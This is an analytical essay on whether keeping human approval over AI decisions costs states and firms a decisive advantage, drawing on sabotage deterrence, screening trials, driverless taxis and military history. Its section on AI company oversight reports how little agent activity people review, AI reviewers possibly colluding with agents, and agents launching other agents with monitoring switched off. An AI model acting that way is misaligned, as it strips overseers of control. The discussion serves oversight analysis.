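Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating "fully autonomous AI research and development", which they call an intelligence recursion, as a red line that would provoke sabotage if crossed. They distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. A state that hands AI research entirely to machines could therefore provoke an attack that a rival that uses the same AI only to assist researchers would avoid. If rivals enforced this red line, every government would have a strong reason to keep people in charge of research.

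*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why rivals might attack first. In a nuclear standoff, let *V* be the value of a successful first strike, *π* the chance that it disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attempting it. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of success, *V*\* is 1,020. If the chance is 1 per cent, *V*\* is 100,000, so almost no prize would justify an attack. Waiting is also safe, because each side can still retaliate later. The paper's model of an AI race lacks this source of stability, because the loser can't retaliate and waiting leaves it with almost nothing.

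The model assumes that whoever first builds human-level AI, and keeps control of it, completely dominates everyone else. If a follower would be only somewhat worse off, waiting becomes more attractive. Fear may still be enough to cause an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could be tempted into preventive conflict even while it is deeply uncertain whether AI can bring such dominance.

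### Would rivals really attack?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the threat of sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage may also fail, since the victim can rebuild a data centre or train its models elsewhere. It might even start a war, as the United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A rival could avoid these risks by stealing the leader's model instead.

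Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack. MAIM makes each side watch for the moment to attack first, and a misreading could start a war. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres. A leading country that did this successfully would have less to fear from delegating decisions to AI.

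Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. They add that the danger of war comes from the race itself, and that small acts of sabotage would warn the leader before anything worse happened. Even a leader that ignored the warnings would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centres, leaving less for research.

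Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later estimated probabilities for the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down also at 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that such conflict slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, though, the delay needs only the first two steps, so its chance should be 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

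These are one analyst's guesses, but even the lower figure would be a large setback for a state hoping to win by a few months. Not all of it counts against full delegation, because China would fear an American lead whether or not American engineers still approved their agents' work, and could attack a restrained leader too. The risk of sabotage weakens the motive to delegate only if delegation makes the lead larger or if rivals can see that people no longer approve decisions.

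### Closed regimes and hidden delegation

Satellites can show rivals a data centre but not whether people approve the work inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that even the usual signs of progress can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than competing American models. A rival might therefore miss a fully automated research programme, or bomb one that people still directed.

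Spies may be better than satellites at detecting that a rival has handed its decisions to AI. Delaney expects China to follow developments inside American AI projects closely, because their security is poor. A company would probably struggle to hide for long that its staff had stopped approving decisions, since the staff would know. But the secret might last long enough for the company to gain an advantage if that took only months. A benefits agency can't keep such a change secret, because the people it accuses receive its letters.

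A closed regime can delegate openly and still face less resistance at home. During the pandemic, Chinese health-code apps assigned people a colour that determined whether they could travel or enter buildings. No independent court could strike the system down. After street protests, the government dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022 and use of the apps declined rapidly, so even this government could not ignore public opinion entirely. Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won an AI race could keep its own society stable.

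Complaints, newspapers and lawsuits exposed Robodebt's mistakes. A government that suppresses such criticism may keep a faulty system running for much longer. Most of the harm would fall on its citizens, so the government would still have a motive to delegate. But if it automated its army's supplies or air defences, the hidden faults would harm the government itself.

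## How much of the gain a restrained rival can keep

Selective sign-off keeps human approval only for the decisions that most need it. The organisation sorts decisions by how much harm a mistake could do, how easily someone could reverse it and how confident the AI is. It lets most decisions take effect at once and sends the rest to a person for approval. It then audits a random sample of the decisions it let through to check whether the sorting works.

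In *AI as strategist*, the economist Gans proposes a similar division for company strategy. A retailer would let AI set stock levels but leave decisions about its brand and which countries to enter to people. AI would also make the decisions in between, such as choosing among proven supply-chain technologies, but people could veto them. His proposal rests on a theoretical model, not on trials in real firms. But a retailer makes thousands of stock decisions for every country it enters, so it would lose little time by having people decide which countries to enter.

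### The arithmetic of selective sign-off

Let *q* be the share of decisions sent to people, *k* the share of total expected harm that comes from those decisions, and *v* the share of that harm that reviewers prevent. Selective sign-off then prevents a share *kv* of total expected harm, with only a share *q* of the reviews needed to check every decision.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a month, and their mistakes would cost $400,000 if nobody checked. Each review costs $20, including the cost of the delay. Except where the table shows a different rate, reviewers prevent 70 per cent of the harm in the decisions they see.

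| Arrangement | Reviews | Harm prevented | Cost of reviews | Net gain over full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 10,000 | $280,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| People review the riskiest 5 per cent, which hold 80 per cent of the harm | 500 | $224,000 | $10,000 | $214,000 |
| The same, but the sorting is no better than chance | 500 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| The sorting works, but reviewers prevent only 10 per cent of the harm they see | 500 | $32,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |

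Reviewing the riskiest 5 per cent of decisions gives four-fifths of the protection of reviewing them all, for a twentieth of the effort. It remains the better choice as long as those decisions account for more than about a third of the harm.

Auditing 200 of the other 9,500 decisions would cost another $4,000. If the audit finds no serious mistakes, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of those 9,500 decisions contain one. There could still be up to about 140 serious mistakes a month. An audit can detect frequent sorting failures, but it will probably miss a rare disaster.

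The time saved by skipping human approval can look large or small depending on the measure. In the earlier speed-ratio example, AI cut a 100-minute task to one minute, and a ten-minute approval for one task in twenty raised the average to 1.5 minutes. The restrained rival keeps more than 99 per cent of the time that full delegation saves, but takes 50 per cent longer per task than its opponent. A company competing on cost would hardly notice the difference, though it could matter a great deal in a race where each task must finish before the next can start.

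### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best measurements of an arrangement that gives riskier cases more human review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations scoring 8 or more, but radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

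*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. AI support cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, from 109,692 to 61,248.

Screening that finds more cancers may not miss fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. That difference could be due to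 chance, but the result ruled out, at the usual level of confidence, an increase of more than 20 per cent, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The arrangement worked because most of the cancers were in the small group of examinations that the AI scored highest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 80,000 women in the trial. In the AI group, the 7 per cent of examinations with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. In the terms used above, *q* was 7 per cent for the second reading and *k* was 85 per cent. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained six cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed the researchers assume, a radiologist would read these low-risk examinations for about 100 hours to find one cancer.

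This value of *k* is probably too high, because it leaves out interval cancers, which nobody found at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Some of the remaining interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

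Radiologists also corrected the AI. Under the trial's rules, they were to call back women with scores in the highest 1 per cent, except for obvious false alarms. In the first analysis they called back only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Calling back all 490 automatically could have added as many as 301 false alarms to the 617 in the AI group.

MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not measure what full delegation would gain or lose. It also covered only one screening programme and one AI system, with mostly experienced radiologists. Another trial, with 31,301 women, let AI clear the low-risk examinations without a radiologist. Reading work fell by 64 per cent and cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but so did the number of women called back. Since full delegation would eliminate all the reading, MASAI's arrangement kept about 44 per cent of the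 possible saving in labour, and the second trial's kept about 64 per cent.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis keep much more of the saving because people make far fewer of the decisions. A Waymo car steers, brakes and changes lanes without human approval. In an unusual situation, such as a blocked road, its software can send a question to a remote human assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a route but doesn't drive, and the software can reject the suggestion.

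In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Compared with one driver per taxi, this keeps about 98 per cent of the saving in drivers' labour, although the company also needs roadside crews, cleaners and mechanics. A competitor that abolished remote help would save at most the other 2 per cent, and would need another way to free stuck cars. Cruise reported using more assistants per car in 2023, about one for every 15 to 20, and said its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

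A driverless taxi can usually stop and wait for a human's answer, so asking for help causes little trouble until many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but some still asked an assistant to confirm. The requests backed up, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo responded to this failure of selective sign-off by delegating more to the software, changing it so that cars would cross such junctions more decisively.

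The assistants also make mistakes. In January 2024, one wrongly told a Waymo car in San Francisco to proceed through a red light, and a moped rider lost control and fell.

### When a person improves the decision

Reviewers help mainly when they are better than the AI at the decisions they receive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations.

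The average combines opposite results. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, evidently because people overruled the AI too often when it was right.

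This evidence counts against requiring approval for every decision, especially since the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and AI has improved greatly since then. It counts less against selective sign-off, because people in most of the experiments considered every case with the AI's advice, whereas selective sign-off should give them the cases where they can add most. The meta-analysis found losses mainly in tasks that involved choosing among options, and larger gains in tasks that involved creating content. Approval is a choice between two options, so a person who helps write the plan may be more useful than one who approves it at the end.

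*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 244 consultants, suggests that how people use AI also matters. The consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. About 27 per cent let the AI do nearly everything and accepted the results with few or no changes. Another 14 per cent kept control of the analysis and used AI only for particular steps, and they chose the correct brand most often. The remaining 60 per cent worked with AI throughout. Some of them asked it to check its own work and believed its confident defence of a wrong answer.

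The consultants chose these styles themselves, so the more accurate ones may simply have been better consultants. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might have given fewer wrong recommendations. Still, more than a quarter of the consultants hardly checked what they submitted, even though they all knew that researchers were evaluating their work. The "human in the loop" at a company could work in any of the three styles.

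### Approval by habit and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become worse at supervising AI as they do it. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view and tend to accept it. Experienced programmers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the practice they need to recognise an unusual mistake.

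The paper also describes a way the AI could make this worse. If its developer trains it on users' approval as evidence of good work, it may learn to produce confident, simple summaries that tired people approve quickly. That would lower *v* without anyone intending it. This is a warning about a possible mechanism, and the paper reviews earlier research rather than reporting a new experiment.

Medicine offers more direct evidence of lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. But Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that when experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI, the share of patients in whom they detected at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4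 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Selective sign-off could reduce these problems or worsen them. A reviewer with 500 decisions a month can read each more carefully than one with 10,000, but a reviewer who sees only unusual cases may forget what ordinary ones look like. In MASAI, radiologists stayed in practice because they still read every examination. If a hospital let AI clear the low-risk examinations, its radiologists would lose that practice.

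Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's, assess related actions as a group, and regularly do some of the work without AI. A company could rotate reviewers, keep approval away from people who profit from it, and add known errors to the queue to see who catches them. It could also check whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although staff might resent being monitored or learn to satisfy the measure.

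These measures take time, and users may dislike them, but a company that reviews few decisions can easily afford them. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of 500 reviews to $40 each would reduce the net gain only from $214,000 to $204,000. If the company reviewed every decision, the same measures would add $200,000 to its costs, more than it gained from reviewing everything.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas someone has to monitor an agent's plan while it is under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools can prevent fatigue in someone who approves actions all day.

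### How little people review at AI companies

The leading AI companies already review their agents' work very selectively. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on two companies' disclosures, put the share of agents' activity that people review at less than 0.01 per cent. At OpenAI, monitoring software escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of coding agents' sessions to people.

For Anthropic, the researchers had to calculate the share. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, a transcript being the record of one agent's session. Those are one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 a week, so the share is

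50 / 100,000,000 to 50 / 50,000,000

or 0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent. This covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It also counts only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who look at their own agents' work.

A tiny *q* can be acceptable if the 50 transcripts contain most of the danger. But if 200 of the week's transcripts were dangerous, even perfect sorting would bring only a quarter of them to a person. Researchers in the MASAI trial could count the cancers that readers missed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable count, so outsiders cannot estimate *k*. They don't know *v* either, because Anthropic did not extensively test its human reviewers or the AI summaries prepared before human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

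Other industries test their reviewers. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans that luggage inspectors check, and records how many they notice. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults in AI agents' work in the same way and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

Most of this review also happens after the agents have acted, so it cannot prevent the first harm. At Anthropic, it almost always takes place within a week. In one incident at OpenAI in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the case three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. An approval requirement would have blocked the action until someone decided, but at this volume OpenAI could require approval only for a small set of actions that it had identified beforehand.

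### Where selective sign-off becomes expensive

Selective sign-off gains less when an organisation cannot tell in advance which decisions are dangerous. If the 5 per cent of decisions rated riskiest in the earlier example accounted for only 45 per cent of the harm, about the share of interval cancers with a top score, the net gain would fall from $214,000 to $116,000. That is still more than reviewing everything would gain, though a rare, ruinous loss from a decision nobody reviewed could change that.

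Human approval becomes expensive when every important decision is urgent. The organisation can employ spare reviewers to wait for requests, but they still need time to understand each one. When even a few seconds' delay is too long, as in missile defence, the restrained rival has to fall back on preset rules.

The third difficulty arises when reviewers know less than the system. A committee may be unable to judge whether an AI's plan for a new model will work, and could do more harm than good by overruling the AI. It can still check whether the budget is acceptable, whether independent tests took place and whether the company could reverse the decision. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even these checks become harder once agents choose the research goals, because people may no longer understand which goals the agents are pursuing or why.

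### AI reviewers

A company can keep review without the delay by giving most of it to another AI. Whether this is full delegation depends on which decisions still need a person's agreement. The company practises selective sign-off if AI reviewers approve routine code but people must approve training runs and releases. If AI reviewers approve everything and people only audit a few transcripts afterwards, the company has delegated fully.

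The boundary is less clear when an AI selects what people see. In MASAI, the AI's score determined which examinations got a second radiologist, but a radiologist saw every image and could call back a woman with a low score. At an AI company, people may never see a transcript that the monitor didn't flag, so *k* cannot exceed the share of the danger that the monitor recognises. If the monitor recognises 80 per cent and reviewers stop 70 per cent of what reaches them, together they stop 56 per cent.

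Besides missing the same errors as the agents they check, AI reviewers might collude with them, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Some OpenAI agents have also launched other agents with monitoring switched off. A company can make this harder by denying agents access to the monitor's controls.

A restrained rival that used AI reviewers could handle routine decisions as fast as a competitor that delegates everything, and would fall behind only on the decisions it keeps for people. On the rest, it would be as exposed as its competitor to mistakes that neither AI notices.

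## Whether early adopters of new military technology gained decisive advantage

A rival that keeps human approval loses for good only if it cannot catch up in time. No army has yet handed every decision to AI, so the closest evidence comes from armies and navies that adopted another powerful technology or method before their rivals did.

Analysts call the largest of these changes military revolutions. In each, armed forces build new technology into many of their weapons, invent new ways of using them and reorganise to do so, and their fighting power then rises dramatically, often tenfold or more. In the magazine essay *Cavalry to Computer*, Krepinevich (1994) counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century, from the longbow to nuclear weapons. He thought reorganisation was usually the hard part, because the major powers all obtained new technology fairly quickly.

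Early leads became shorter over time. France took more than a century to adopt the infantry methods England used to beat it at Crécy in 1346. The other European powers needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's army. Krepinevich found no power in the two centuries since then that kept a new kind of warfare to itself for long. But he called short monopolies "real and often decisive in war".

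Both findings can be true, because a war can end before the losing side has adapted. Let *W* be the time a leader needs to turn its advantage into a lasting result, such as a conquest, and *C* the time its rivals need to notice the advantage and copy or counter it. The advantage can be decisive only if

*W* < *C*

### Why some innovations spread slowly

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who also co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, argues that *C* depends largely on how much money an innovation requires and how far an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Most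 navies never adopted them and instead prepared to sink them with submarines and missiles.

Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which is cheap but forces a terrorist group to change how it works. In his statistical analysis of 233 groups, newer groups were more likely to adopt the tactic, which he attributed to their flexibility.

Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, dispute this explanation. Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks and the war that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing, whether or not new groups are more flexible. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of motive (armoured vehicles per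 soldier in the army each group was fighting), Horowitz's variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so counting armoured vehicles is a poor measure of motive. The dispute concerns suicide bombing only, and Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation limits the spread of other innovations, including drones. Their distinction between actors that cannot adopt an innovation and actors that do not want to applies directly to a rival that keeps human approval by choice. Such a rival may be able to drop the approval requirement much faster than a navy can build a carrier.

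### Six early leads

| Innovation | First to adopt it | What an early lead won | When rivals matched or countered it | Whether it became dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle gun and military railways | Prussia, which adopted the rifle in 1841 | Victory over Austria in seven weeks in 1866 | France introduced a better rifle in 1866 but did not match Prussia's organisation | In Germany, but not over Europe |
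| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | No war came while the lead was largest | Germany partly by 1910 | No |
| Armoured warfare | Germany, by 1940 | Conquest of France in six weeks | Within a few years | Over France until 1944, but not over Britain or the Soviet Union |
| Aircraft carriers | Britain, 1918 | Britain won little, but Japan used carriers to great effect in 1941–42 | The United States beat Japan's carriers at Midway in June 1942 | Lasting American superiority at sea |
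| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | Japan's surrender, in part | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | No |
| Gunpowder weapons | China | European states later took the lead and built empires | Not for centuries | Yes, but several European states shared it |

The needle gun was a rifle that soldiers loaded from the rear. A Prussian could fire it about five times a minute while lying down, whereas an Austrian with a muzzle-loader usually stood up to reload and fired about twice. Other armies had known about the gun for years, but many officers feared that soldiers would waste ammunition. At the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, Austria lost about 44,000 men, roughly half of them prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

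The needle gun was only part of Prussia's advantage over Austria. Prussia brought its troops to the frontier on five railway lines, while Austria relied mainly on one. France's new Chassepot rifle had about twice the needle gun's range, yet Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71 with better artillery and faster mobilisation.

Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* was the first battleship armed almost entirely with big guns, and it made older battleships obsolete. Germany immediately began building similar ships. Krepinevich reports that Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, worried most about the years from 1906 to 1910, before Germany could partly offset Britain's lead. Britain did not go to war in those years, so it gained no lasting advantage from its lead.

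The new ship even helped Germany catch up, according to Horowitz, because it devalued Britain's large existing fleet. A navy with 40 old battleships loses its two-to-one lead over a navy with 20 if the old ships become worthless and each navy builds four new ones. Britain still had 28 dreadnoughts to Germany's 16 at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, but mainly because it had built more of them, not because it had built the first.

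The German victory of 1940 is the closest parallel to a contest between two sides with equally good AI. In Krepinevich's account, British and French armoured forces roughly equalled Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had concentrated their tanks in divisions with their own infantry and artillery, coordinated them by radio and supported them from the air. Germany had used these methods in Poland eight months earlier, but France did not adapt in time. The German plan also contributed to the victory by sending the main attack through the weakly defended Ardennes.

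For France, *W* was six weeks and *C* was longer. The English Channel and the size of the Soviet Union gave Germany's other opponents more time. By the end of the war, the Allies had adopted the German method "with massively more aircraft and tanks", according to a Lawfare review of a later book by Krepinevich. Better procedure can therefore defeat an equally equipped opponent, but it did not give Germany a lead over opponents who survived the first campaign.

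Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck but did not keep its lead. Krepinevich suggests that Britain had to prepare for several kinds of naval war, while Japan and the United States each concentrated on fighting the other in the Pacific. Japan developed first-rate naval aviation with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 but lost four carriers at Midway six months later and could not replace them as fast as American shipyards built new ones. The United States has led in carrier warfare ever since because of its wealth and experience.

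The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years but gave the United States no control over its main rival, the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and partly because it was unwilling to use them for that purpose. During those years the Soviet Union consolidated communist rule in eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, perhaps too few to defeat a country whose army could have invaded western Europe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons, but American leaders did not try it. Soviet spies obtained details of the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed.

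### The lead that lasted for centuries

Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons technology by the 1700s, though they did not invent it. Between 1492 and 1914 they conquered or colonised more than 80 per cent of the world, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*. The economic historian Philip Hoffman explains this by modelling war as a tournament in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*.

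In the model's simplest form, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to have an army at all, then chooses how much military effort to make, at a cost of *c*₁ or *c*₂ per unit. A ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total effort. Each adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to expected winnings, which makes the total effort

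*Z* = *P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If the prize is 100 and both rulers pay 1 per unit of effort, each spends 25 for an even chance of the prize, and so expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost *b*. If one ruler has to pay 4 per unit, that ruler's expected gain before *b* falls to 4. If *b* is 5, two equal rulers would fight, but the weaker of two such unequal rulers would stay out, and neither would make much effort.

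Rulers improved their weapons by using them, so more effort produced more innovation. Western Europe had many rulers of similar strength who fought often, raised money for it, relied on gunpowder weapons and could copy one another. A review of Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* in Insight Turkey (2017) stresses that only western Europe met all the conditions of Hoffman's model without interruption. China collected less tax, had to defend itself against nomads and invested inconsistently in gunpowder weapons, according to EH.net's review of the same book. The nineteenth-century Opium Wars exposed how far China had fallen behind.

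European conquest is the best historical support for a decisive lead, although weapons were only part of the cause. Disease killed much of the population of the Americas, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only after 1880, with industrial weapons. Rival European states also shared the lead. Because they copied one another, none gained lasting control of the rest. They pulled ahead of other regions by improving their weapons faster for centuries, although China had started first.

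### The early adopters that won little

Famous cases make adopting military technology early look more rewarding than it is, because people are more likely to remember innovations that won wars. For example, if five of 100 innovations brought a great victory, and historians remember those five but only five of the others, half the remembered cases are victories, although only one innovation in 20 brought one.

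Some early adopters gained little even from technologies that later proved important. In 1917 nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines at Cambrai within hours. The British had made no plans to exploit a breakthrough, and a German counterattack soon recovered much of the ground. In 1870 the French army had an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, but kept it so secret that few soldiers learned to use it well. France also led in submarines in the late nineteenth century, yet Germany made much greater use of them in the First World War.

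The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces usually matters more than its technology. Since 1918, he writes, armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, using cover and moving in small groups while others suppress the enemy with fire. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. Better weapons do the most harm to armies that fail to do these things.

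One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British armoured divisions with great superiority in tanks and aircraft failed to break through a deep German defence. He also explains the American victory over Iraq in 1991 partly by the quality of the defence, since Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly. Advanced technology alone could not explain the result, because American Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses.

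Biddle limits his argument to large land wars, so it does not settle what would happen in air defence or cyber attack. On land, it implies that the advantage of full delegation depends on the opponent's skill. A drone's ability to strike in two seconds helps little if the enemy's tanks stay hidden all day. If the tanks are standing in an open field, the drone may destroy all of them, but an army that needs a minute to approve each strike may also do so.

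### Technologies that take decades

The six cases mostly concern particular weapons, while AI has many uses. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into most kinds of work, and needs many related inventions before it delivers its full benefits. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and partly through their effect on civilian industry.

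Electricity improved radio, searchlights, the control of naval guns and factory production, but it did not produce the electric rays and other war-winning weapons that writers in the late nineteenth century expected. The practical dynamo dates from 1866, yet even the leading militaries did not widely use electricity's main applications until shortly before the First World War. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Officers might resist handing all decisions to AI for the same reason.

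Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether a military's success with new technology depends on a strong civilian industry. Russia came fairly close to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrow set of skills. It fell much further behind in electricity because it had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from unprotected radio messages and captured about 100,000 men.

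Horowitz has suggested that AI could narrow the gaps between militaries if civilian companies lead its development, since commercial technology spreads easily. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a technology is much easier than using it throughout an armed force, so AI may favour countries that are already strong. They estimate that AI's full military effect could take until around the 2050s if it follows the same timetable as electricity.

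That date is uncertain because it rests mainly on one earlier technology. They note evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner, and an army can copy software far faster than it can build power stations. Their argument also concerns the time it takes to absorb AI, and an army that keeps human approval needs that time too. Until an army has built AI into its supply, communications and planning, AI makes few decisions in those areas that humans could stop approving.

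### How one military is absorbing AI

The American armed forces have adopted some new technology quickly and some slowly. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports an official's estimate that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Even if they often struck a target more than once, they could evidently process targets much faster than they struck them.

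Physical systems have spread much more slowly. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The Army spent about a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed.

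Human approval is only one of the eight kinds of obstacle Steckler identifies, which also include technical limits, military culture, shortages of factories and parts, testing, and training. Approval can cause long delays. Pilots recalled waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. But the length of the delay depends heavily on commanders' decisions, so they could shorten it in much less time than it takes to build a drone factory.

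An army that stopped requiring human approval would still face most of the other obstacles. It might also create a new one, because soldiers won't use a system they don't trust. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

A major war would remove many of these obstacles. Ukraine cut its approval process for new drones and other uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a war with China to bring similar urgency, but warns that factories, supply chains and retraining might still take too long. If they do, the war could end before the US army has finished changing, as happened to France in 1940.

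### How far history applies to full delegation

Removing human approval is a change of procedure that costs little money. If a system can already work without approval, an army may need to do little more than change the settings, as Patriot crews did in 1991 when they switched to automatic mode. In that case, Horowitz's theory predicts that rivals will copy the change quickly, which makes *C* short.

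Other systems would need more preparation. An army that relies on officers to recognise friendly aircraft needs another way to recognise them before it removes the officers. A restrained army could shorten *C* by testing unsupervised modes and training crews to use them in peacetime, while keeping the modes switched off. If it could then switch within two days, an opponent would have to win a lasting advantage within that time. A surprise attack on headquarters and missile sites might do so, but a conventional invasion probably would not.

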